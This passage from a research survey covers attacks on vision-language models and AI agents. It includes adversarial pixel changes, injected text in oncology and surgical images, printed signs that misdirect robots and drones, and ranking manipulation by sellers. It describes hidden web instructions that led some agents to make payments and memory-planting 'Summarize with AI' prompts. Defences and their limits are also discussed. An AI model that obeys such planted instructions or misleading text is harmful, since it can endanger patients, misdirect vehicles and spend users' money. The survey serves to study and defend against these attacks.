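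An attacker who also writes the question can come much closer to making the model appear to confirm a false story. The researchers altered a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death so that Grok perceived a photo of Musk, then asked Grok who it was. Grok correctly identified Musk in the photo it perceived, and anyone reading the exchange below the headline would conclude that Musk had died.

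Real attacks are less effective than the oracle, especially when the picture contains text. Many VLMs read text well, so altering only the photo in a screenshot of a news article failed on every model. The researchers had to alter the whole screenshot, and even then the model identified the right person if the question directed it to the text. Attacks on photos of medicine boxes needed changes of up to 32/255. With changes that large, a photo of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects, passed for a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models always said it was safe in pregnancy, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug.

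A long answer can also reveal the attack. When Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes, it praised their resemblance to Air Jordans, which might make a buyer suspicious.

### How well image classifiers hold up

Researchers have studied adversarial examples in plain image classifiers for more than a decade. Their tests usually give the attacker full access to the model, so the attack doesn't need to transfer from another model. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), an undefended face classifier recognised 95.8% of ordinary test images. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 (about 8/255), the classifier recognised none.

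The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right label anyway. The aim is to

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the model's weights, y is the correct label, δ is the change to the image and L measures the error. The maximum represents the most damaging change the attacker can make, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error that remains.

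*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model on each of three benchmarks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photos in 1,000.

| Benchmark | Largest change per value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
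|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these results may no longer be the best. Faster adversarial training methods give less protection. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a fast method on a small network, slightly above earlier fast methods.

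Some of the accuracy gap between adversarially trained models and the best ordinary model comes from the ordinary model's better design. When Bunzel compared models with the same architecture on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on average, about half the 17.9-point gap to the best ordinary model. The loss also grows with the size of the change the defence has to withstand. With the training method in *SORA* (2026), ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.9% to 67.7% as the maximum change (ε) rose from 4/255 to 16/255, while accuracy under attack fell from 66.9% to 27.1%.

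Whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one in a hundred images is an attack and the best ordinary ImageNet model gets all of those wrong. Out of 1,000 images, it would make about 99 mistakes, 89 of them on images that weren't attacked. The most robust model would make about 214 mistakes, 4 of them on attacked images. The ordinary model makes fewer mistakes overall, but an attacker chooses which ones to cause, and missing one weapon at a security scanner could matter more than mislabelling a hundred harmless objects.

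### Words inside medical images

Writing on a picture is much easier than calculating pixel changes, which takes some expertise. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including scans, skin photos and microscope slides. They added an instruction to describe the organ but call it healthy, placing it in the text prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. They made 594 attacks on four models from 2024, all of which newer models have since replaced.

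| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or low-contrast text, which a doctor could easily overlook, worked about as well as large text in attacks on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast made the attacks much weaker on the two Claude models. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ethically reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. On the other three models, neither this prompt nor a second model that looked for malicious content helped.

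The attacker would need access to the image before the model reads it, for example at an outside radiology practice or through a malicious browser extension. The study is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often it would harm patients, because it used few patients and the models missed many lesions even without an attack.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 video clips of operations. The eight tasks included spotting bleeding and spotting a forgotten sponge. Misleading text shown throughout a clip lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, from 80% to 50%, and that of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 16%. Text shown for only a small part of the clip lowered accuracy less.

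Some of the text contained no command. A caption falsely stating that there was no bleeding made models miss it, and a caption falsely stating that there was bleeding made them report it. Captions that falsely stated there was bleeding reduced Qwen's accuracy on clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%.

### Printed signs that misdirect robots

A robot that uses a VLM to decide where to go may read any sign in front of its camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small robotic car with another robot in its path. The attacker could place a printed sign in view but couldn't touch the car or its software. The attacker also knew the car's task and system prompt, and could test signs on the same VLM beforehand.

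Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to go forward in 4% of trials. A sign telling it to proceed raised the rate to 88% when attached to the robot in front and 93% when placed to the side. With InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the robot and 42% with it to the side. In a simulation, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the researchers put a "Safe to land" sign on the debris, the drone chose the dangerous roof in 92% of runs.

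The wording mattered most, but design also had a large effect. In a landing test on still images with GPT-4o, plain black-and-white signs with well-chosen words succeeded 25.5% of the time. The success rate rose to 72.8% when the researchers also adjusted the signs' colour, font, size and position. The signs also worked on images that the researchers hadn't used to design them.

Conventional traffic-sign recognition has some protection that these VLM systems lack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a stop sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the system at every moment when it could detect the sign. An attack that worked 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments would succeed at all ten only about 35% of the time. The same memory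 could help an attacker who wants the system to detect a sign that isn't there, since a single false detection could persist.

### Misreading a picture or obeying it

The robot car and the watch recommendation went wrong for different reasons. The car's model, GPT-4o, recognised the obstacle but followed the sign anyway. In its written explanation, it mentioned the robot ahead, read the sign correctly and warned of a collision, but then cited the sign as a reason to move forward. The models in the watch test judged a cheap watch as if it were a more valuable one.

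Text in a picture can also mislead a model without giving it an order. "Safe to land" is a false statement, like a false news report. In another test by Burbano and colleagues, the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car made a drone's tracking software identify it as a police car. Training a model to ignore commands in images wouldn't prevent either mistake. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which simple misleading labels lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models.

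It can be hard to tell whether a model misread the scene or relied on the text. When Zhang, Qadir and colleagues had models describe the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding, false captions made many of these intermediate answers wrong too. They conclude that the text disrupts perception. But the model may instead rely on the caption and then write observations that agree with it, since its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer.

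The same words can also affect a model differently as text than as an image. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that instructions in plain text worked about five times as often as instructions in images on GPT-4o, and about twice as often on Claude. On Qwen3-VL and Mistral, the two worked about equally well. Images are still useful to an attacker when they work less often, because a filter that checks only text won't detect the instructions in them.

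### Changing the image before the model reads it

A developer can try to destroy an attacker's pixel changes by compressing, blurring or otherwise cleaning the image. Jia and colleagues tested six such methods on six commercial models, using 100 pairs of images per model.

| Processing | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 77.8% |
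| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a learned compression method | 61.8% |
| Median filter over 3 × 3 pixels | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a learned cleaning method | 58.7% |

The best method still let more than half of the attacks through. An older attack lost more of its effect, with its success rate falling from 63.8% to 29.7% under DISCO, so a developer who tests only known attacks could easily overestimate the protection. An attacker who knows which method the developer uses can also optimise the changes to an image so that they still work after processing.

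Adapting the attack in this way has defeated many defences. Zhang and colleagues recount three reviews in which researchers broke ten detection methods, seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference, and thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020. Zhang and colleagues also found that models shown an original and its altered version side by side could identify the altered one by its visible noise. In normal use the original isn't available, and an attacker could try to make the noise less visible.

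None of this processing is likely to keep a printed sign from misleading a model, because any filter that leaves the picture clear enough to be useful will probably leave large letters readable too. Removing all text would block the signs used in the robot tests, but the robot would then also miss a road worker's stop sign.

### What randomised smoothing guarantees

A classifier that survives every known attack might fail against a new one. Certified defences prove that no change up to a certain size can alter an image's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have both such a proof and a correct label. It cannot exceed accuracy under attack, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, because an image with a valid proof keeps its label under any attack within the size limit.

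Randomised smoothing provides such proofs for large networks. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the label can't change if the attacker's change is shorter than

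R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28. The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from the worst case. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the top label's probability can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the runner-up's can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). R is the distance at which these two bounds are equal, so the runner-up cannot match the top label's probability at any smaller distance.

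With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

At that distance, both probabilities could be 50%. If the two probabilities start closer together, with pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.4, the radius shrinks to about 0.13.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a photo. Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives a change of length 12.2, 19 times the radius. If the attacker changes every value by the same amount, the guarantee covers less than half a brightness level out of 255. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 3,072 values, it covers almost three levels. Covering 8/255 on the larger photo with the same probabilities would take noise with σ of about 9.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no classifier could recognise anything through that much noise.

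The method also requires the classifier to process many noisy copies of every image. The method estimates pA and pB from those copies, so in practice the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee applies to a label from a fixed list and doesn't extend directly to a VLM's written answer. It also means only that the label will stay the same, even if that label was wrong to begin with.

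The guarantee also does not cover rotating the image or adding a large sign, which both usually change the pixels by far more than R. It does not apply at all to a genuine photo with a false caption below it, because nobody has changed the photo.

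## Product and web text that steers rankings and purchases

Sellers write most of the text that shopping software reads about their products, so they can influence the software without altering a photo or hiding an instruction. Website owners have long adjusted their pages to appear higher in search results, a practice called search engine optimisation (SEO). Generative engine optimisation (GEO) applies the same idea to LLMs, with sellers editing their content so that models that rank products, answer questions or make purchases show it more prominently.

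### How a model ranks a list

Suppose a shopper asks for a blender and the software finds ten. It puts the request and their names and descriptions into one prompt, and asks the model to list the blenders from best to worst. The model writes the list from the top, and each name depends on the whole prompt and the names already written.

A blender seller who controls one of ten product descriptions can't change the request, the ranking instructions or the other nine descriptions. But the seller can raise the blender's rank with any wording that makes its name more likely to come early in the answer. The order in which the products are listed can also affect their ranks (position bias), so if a test uses only one order, a high rank may be due to the product's position rather than its description.

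### Information, persuasion and text aimed at the model

An informative rewrite adds or clarifies facts that a buyer could use, such as how much a blender's jug holds. A persuasive rewrite makes the blender sound better, such as by claiming that it outshines the competition. Text aimed at the model is of no use to a buyer. It may be a command to list the product first, or a string of odd-looking tokens that happens to raise the product's ranking.

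People disagree about which edits to product text are acceptable. If a seller adds a true statistic only to climb the ranking, someone who judges by the effect on the buyer would allow it because the statistic is useful, while someone who judges by the seller's purpose might not. Researchers often call rewriting in a fixed style "white-hat", a term for well-meaning hacking, because the rewriter doesn't tamper with the ranking system. Yet one of these styles, LLM Guidance, opens the description with a summary written for an LLM to read. Others add statistics or quotations, which help a buyer only if they are true.

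### Fifteen methods on one benchmark

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, May 2026, since revised) compares 15 methods under the same conditions. The benchmark contains 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and each of the 729 items is the target in turn. A method may change only the target's description.

- Three methods (STS, RAF and StealthRank) add a string of tokens to the end of the description. They optimise it with gradients from the ranker's own weights, much as attackers optimise the pixels of an image.
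- Two methods have an LLM write a persuasive ending. Zero-Shot writes it once. TAP writes several, tests each on the ranker, and develops the best five further, for up to five rounds.
- Ten methods have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the whole description in a fixed style, with no access to the ranker.

The researchers put each list into ten random orders and took the target's median rank, using the same ten orders before and after the edit. They measured the improvement as the normalised rank gain:

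gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

A product that climbs from 8th to 3rd in a list of ten gains 5/9, or 0.56, and one that climbs from last to first gains 1. The table shows results for the main ranker, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Access to the ranker | Average gain | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Test queries | 0.179 | 24% |
| Rewrite combining all styles | None | 0.125 | 22% |
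| Rewrite with added quotations | None | 0.105 | 15% |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | None | 0.083 | 9% |
| Zero-Shot | None | 0.053 | 7% |
| StealthRank | Weights | 0.031 | 10% |
| RAF | Weights | 0.026 | 6% |
| STS (30 targets only) | Weights | 0.013 | 0% |

In a list of ten, TAP's average gain is about 1.6 places and the combined rewrite's is about 1.1.

Access to the weights helped surprisingly little, probably because the attacker didn't know the ranking prompt. The three gradient methods optimised their strings against other prompts, and the strings lost most of their effect under the ranker's actual prompt. Persuasive writing seems to transfer better between prompts. TAP had the advantage of testing its text on the real prompt. An attacker with both the weights and the prompt might do better than any of these, but Nimase and colleagues didn't test that.

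TAP's lead over the combined rewrite was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the two performed about equally on GPT-4o-mini. A seller who asks a chatbot for one rewrite may therefore do nearly as well as one who tests dozens of versions on the ranking system.

The gains depend heavily on the ranker. The combined rewrite gained 0.279 on Mistral-7B but only 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini, where no method exceeded 0.099. The order of the methods was similar on all four LLM rankers, but these are all small models from 2024, so the benchmark is better evidence of which methods work best than of how far they would move a product in a current shop.

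The results were different for a cross-encoder, an older kind of ranker that scores each item separately against the request. Adding quotations lowered the target's rank. LLM Guidance had the largest effect of any method, probably because its opening summary repeats the words of the request.

Published GEO gains can also depend on how they are measured. When Nimase and colleagues took texts from StealthRank's own software and scored them under the shared conditions, the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05.

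### What gets past a filter

A shop could screen product descriptions before ranking them. Nimase and colleagues asked another LLM, Qwen2.5-14B, whether each description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set the threshold so that the model wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. They also tried a keyword filter that looks for 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "best" and "top choice", and flags about 6% of the originals.

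The researchers restored the original text of every flagged description to measure the gain left after filtering. The last column combines the two filters, which together wrongly flag 10% of the original descriptions.

| Method | Gain with no filter | Edits flagged by the judge | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, with text by Llama | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.054 |
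| TAP, with text by Qwen | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| All styles combined | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The combined rewrite kept 86% of its gain after the judge's screening, partly because most of the edits the judge caught hadn't raised the product's ranking. The keyword filter stopped most of that gain but let through four in five of the rewrites that added statistics. A filter for improbable text would catch only the gradient methods, because the other methods in the table made the descriptions more predictable than the originals.

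For the combined rewrite, the judge misses more than two-thirds of the edited descriptions at a threshold that avoids flagging most honest sellers. A common measure of detector quality would hide this, because the judge still scores a randomly chosen edited description above a randomly chosen original 91% of the time.

Even the false-positive rate is hard to keep steady across datasets. A threshold calibrated to flag 5% of the originals in four of the datasets flagged 43% of the originals in the fifth. None of the methods was designed to deceive the judge, so a seller who set out to deceive it might get more text past it.

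### What shopping agents choose

A higher ranking helps a seller only if it leads to sales. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and asked AI agents to buy one. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each version they shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings and review counts. They also labelled some products "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", or added a notice that few were left. Because they assigned all these changes at random, they could measure how each one affected the agents' choices.

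The researchers fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability that the agent picks product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ).

Uⱼ is a score that adds the product's basic appeal to the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews. A feature that adds β to the score multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.89. The tag would raise a product's chance of being bought from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 24.3% (odds of 2.89 to 9).

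The table shows such a product with one change at a time. The figures for price and position come from applying the same calculation to the study's estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
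| Bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

All three agents favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, Claude the two in the middle and Gemini the two on the right, so a seller can't buy one position that is best for every agent. The "Sponsored" tag lowered sales at any given position, though an advertiser may still sell more if the advertisement puts the product in a better position.

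Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position still mattered when they received a plain text list, so the effect did not come from the page layout. A model update could reverse the preference, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favouring the bottom row in its preview version to favouring the top row in its official release.

The agents also made simple mistakes. When eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose that one 28.7% of the time. All three models now have successors, so these figures are out of date for current agents. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* describes a 2026 version of the study that again found large differences between models.

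Allouah and colleagues tested what a seller could do about this by having an AI model rewrite one product's description. They gave the model the page and every product's share of sales, and told it not to invent features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. About a quarter of the rewrites had a statistically significant effect, and one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

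In these experiments the agent makes the purchase. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) instead models a market in which the AI shows a customer its few top-ranked products and the customer chooses among them. A seller then only has to get a product onto that shortlist, but must still persuade the customer to choose it.

### The price of one sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of a single added sentence in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised its price step by step. Each product carried the sentence in half the trials and came first in half. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model still chooses the product with the sentence when it costs a fraction g more, then

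price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½.

The audit tested seven models on choices of headphones and coffee machines in 113,472 trials. At equal prices, six of the tested sentences each won at least 95% of the choices, so they would have seemed about equally strong in a test that used only equal prices. But their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones.

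Paying more because of a sentence can be reasonable. A claim that 10,000 customers chose the product would be useful evidence if it were true, and Buecheler and colleagues don't treat its effect as proof of bias. But one test compared two listings that gave the same fact, one as nine out of ten buyers keeping the product and the other as one in ten returning it. The positive wording still produced one of the largest premiums, which must come from the presentation because the wording gave the model no extra information.

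The researchers also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each choice without writing any text. Most of the sentences didn't sway it, but the strongest claims about sales did, so the effect doesn't depend on a model writing out its answer.

### A fake licence and a fake finance site

Criminals can use the same techniques to attract an agent to a page and then give it instructions. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published around the start of July 2026, describes two sites that do this. Zscaler sells security software, and the report lists its own platform's detection name for the threat.

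The owner of one site disguised it as the documentation for a Python library, a package of reusable code, and filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly when an agent looked for help with an error. The owner also added hidden text and metadata telling the agent that it could fix the error by buying a developer key for $3. Human visitors saw a request for the same payment.

Zscaler built an agent with tools for browsing and paying, and ran it on 26 models in a closed test environment with no real money. Four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit and didn't need anyone's approval, so the test measures what a model will do when no outside safeguard can stop the payment.

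There is no evidence that the site deceived a real agent. SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small sum the site requested. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media he suspects the attacker deliberately set the price low enough to fall within most agents' spending limits. If he's right, a limit would cap the loss from each payment but wouldn't prevent the payment.

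The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used a similar-looking address. It contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official site and rank it first. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which addresses were trustworthy, and varied the other information they were given.

- When a model saw only the fake site, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.
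- When it saw the fake site among other pages, but not the real one, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- When it also saw the real DeBank site, no model accepted the fake.

As with false trading news, evidence from outside the text helped, although only two models had made a mistake without it. The developer also has to know the real address in advance, which is easy for a well-known service and hard for an unfamiliar shop.

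### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Ordinary businesses also plant instructions. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on websites whose "Summarize with AI" button links to the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. Many assistants store facts and preferences between conversations, so one click could affect advice the user asks for weeks later.

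Microsoft examined 60 days of links from email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included finance, health and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools let a site owner add such a button without writing the prompt, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to increase a company's presence in AI answers.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether anyone bought something as a result. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it makes Copilot, one of the targeted assistants, and sells software that searches for these links.

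Marking untrusted web text doesn't help here because the company's text arrives in the box where the user types, so the assistant has little basis for treating it as someone else's. Users can find the instruction in the assistant's saved memories and delete it, but only if they think to check.

### Pages that people and software read differently

A "deceptive pattern" is a page design that steers visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a cookie banner that hides the button to refuse tracking. In *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) study deceptive patterns that also target AI systems reading the page. Some of these pages carry content that software extracts but people can't see. In one example, a cookie banner looks normal, but the image's transparency channel contains a hidden statement that all the cookies are strictly necessary. A model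 that reads this statement could describe the banner to the visitor as harmless.

Such pages have more influence when few other pages cover the same topic. A data void is a search query for which hardly any reliable content exists, so whoever publishes first can dominate what search engines and AI systems find. The made-up Python library is probably an example, because nobody else had a reason to write about it. Shi and colleagues call the planting of misleading pages for AI systems to collect "AI grooming". The attacker only has to publish, and needs no access to anyone's data, unlike someone who poisons a training dataset. The page can then affect a model during training, or later when the model searches the web.

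Shi and colleagues' defence, DPAgent, sits between the web page and its reader. It filters out suspicious pages, explores the rest, looks for deceptive patterns and repairs them. It removed 91% of the simplest AI-generated imitations of whole pages. In detecting deceptive patterns, it scored 0.82 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of patterns found. It repaired 89.7% of the patterns it had correctly identified. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't observe whether planted pages change a commercial model, so the threat to model training remains plausible but unmeasured.

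### When every seller optimises

In the mock shop, every purchase goes to one of eight products, so the 5.6 points that a rewritten description gained with GPT-4.1 came from the seven competitors, which lost an average of 0.8 points each. Their sellers have a reason to rewrite their descriptions too, but the products can't all gain share, just as the résumés that all carried the same praise couldn't all move up. Allouah and colleagues changed only one description at a time, so their results don't show how much of the gain would remain if competitors also rewrote theirs.

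Sellers may even end up worse off, because an assistant, unlike a ranking, can leave products out of its answer. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier research on commercial search assistants in which crafted pages promoted one seller's product and discredited its rivals. As more sellers used such pages, the assistants recommended all of the products less often. Each seller still had a reason to use crafted pages, so the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

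Whether buyers lose depends partly on the shop. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates six sellers of different quality, a platform that ranks them, and an AI agent that buys. The agent is a formula with biases based on measurements of real models, including measurements from the mock shop. Sellers learned by trial and error how aggressively to write their descriptions and how much to bid for a good position. The platform learned how much weight to give those bids. Affonso measured the buyers' surplus, the quality of the product minus its price.

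| Who adapts | Buyers' surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Buyers gained when only the sellers adapted, because the platform still ranked products by quality. The better sellers earned more on each sale and could spend more on their descriptions, so the best products tended to have the most polished descriptions. Once the platform gave priority to high bidders, the seller of a poor product could buy the top position, and a polished description then helped to sell it. The combined loss is more than double the sum of the two separate effects, which is 17.4%.

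In a further test, Affonso fixed how much bids counted in the ranking and let only the sellers adapt. Their changes still helped buyers when bids made up two-thirds of the ranking, but cut buyers' surplus by 69.2% when bids alone determined it.

The favourable result depends on two assumptions that may not hold with LLMs. First, good sellers benefit in the simulation because persuasive descriptions are expensive, but the combined rewrite in the GEO benchmark took one request to a cheap model, which sellers of bad products can also afford. Second, the simulated platform ranks products by their true quality. A real platform has to estimate quality, and if it uses an LLM to do so from the descriptions, the ranking meant to keep sellers honest will depend on what they write.

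## AI-written material as evidence for other AI systems

A good cover letter used to tell an employer something because it took skill and time to write. Economists call this a costly signal, an idea that Michael Spence set out in 1973. Such a signal separates strong candidates from weak ones when the gain from getting the job lies between their costs of producing it:

cost to a strong candidate < gain < cost to a weak candidate

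When a good cover letter is worth the effort for strong candidates but not for weak ones, only strong candidates write one. If a chatbot reduces the effort enough to make it worthwhile for both groups, everyone sends a good letter, and neither a recruiter nor a screening program can use the letters to tell candidates apart, even if every word is true.

This matters most where employers have little other information about applicants. Employers on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for freelance work, receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* from the Tuck School of Business. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) study that market by measuring how closely each application fits the job posting.

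### Gaming a pass mark

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a school that picks pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Once the school begins to reward the number of books, it is no longer good evidence, because parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

Their model is a game with two moves. The decision maker publishes a classifier f, which accepts or rejects people. A person with true features x then chooses the features x′ to show, at a cost of c(x, x′), and changes them only if

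f(x′) − f(x) > c(x, x′).

The left-hand side is the gain from acceptance. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so the gain is 2, but a gain of 1 keeps the arithmetic simpler. If the gain and the cost are equal, the person changes nothing.

Suppose screening software scores applicants from 0 to 100, the pass mark is 70, raising a score costs an applicant 0.1 a point, and passing is worth 1 to them. A rise of less than 10 points is then worth its cost, so everyone with a true score above 60 passes. An employer who knows this can move the mark to 80, so that only people with a true score above 70 pass. But someone with a true score of 75 then has to spend 0.5 on polishing to get a place they deserved anyway.

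Suppose a new tool cuts the cost of each extra point to 0.01. Even someone who starts at 0 can reach 70 for 0.7, so everyone passes and the employer learns nothing from the score. The employer would need a pass mark of 170 to select the same applicants as before, but the scale ends at 100.

For many kinds of cost, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a classifier arbitrarily close to the best possible one. On review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, it outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. But the best possible classifier may still be poor, as it is when a point costs 0.01. Hardt and colleagues also don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

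### Does AI cheapen talk?

A cheaper letter doesn't have to be a less informative one. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and colleagues, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, write the quality of a pitch as

s = a + e + b + noise,

where a is the sender's effort, e is expertise, and b is the boost from AI, which varies from person to person. The reader sees only s and wants to know e. If ρ is the correlation between expertise and pitch quality, the reader's average squared error is (1 − ρ²) × Var(e).

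The result depends on who gets the larger boost. Everyone in this model chooses the same effort, so effort drops out and

ρ² = (Var(e) + C)² / [Var(e) × (Var(e) + Var(b) + 2C + Var(noise))],

where C is the covariance between expertise and boost. It is positive if experts gain more from AI and negative if non-experts do. With the variances of expertise and noise both set to 1, the error without AI is 0.50. The table shows what happens when AI adds a boost with a variance of 2.

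| Who gains more from AI | C | Reader's error |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | −0.5 | 0.92 |
| Neither group | 0 | 0.75 |
| Experts | 1 | 0.33 |

If the tool gave everyone the same boost, the error would stay at 0.50, because the reader could subtract the boost. The harm comes from differences in the boost that are mostly unrelated to expertise, or that favor people with less of it.

In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues tested this with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. Half of the writers applied for jobs in data science or management consulting, and the others pitched start-ups in retail or education. Each wrote for one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then using ChatGPT to rewrite the text. Evaluators with experience in the field, who knew whether ChatGPT had been available, estimated the probability that each writer was an expert.

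ChatGPT made the pitches better and more alike, raising their average rating from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5 and reducing the variance of the ratings by about 9%. With or without ChatGPT, the evaluators estimated that 45% of the pitchers were experts (the true figure was about half). But ChatGPT made them less certain about who the experts were, and their accuracy fell by an estimated 4% to 9%.

That range needs some care because the 9% comes from the logarithm of the squared error. The ordinary squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could be chance. The evaluators were also poor judges even without ChatGPT. Answering 50% every time would have given a squared error of 0.25, lower than theirs in either condition. Only 54% of the pitches they rated more than 80% likely to be by an expert actually were.

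The loss varied by group. Among writers from English-speaking countries, non-experts gained more from ChatGPT than experts did, while the reverse was true among writers from other countries. There is also some evidence that evaluators judged writers from other countries more accurately when those writers could use ChatGPT. One possible reason is that the experts already knew the English terms in their field and could direct the tool better.

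### Cover letters in the field

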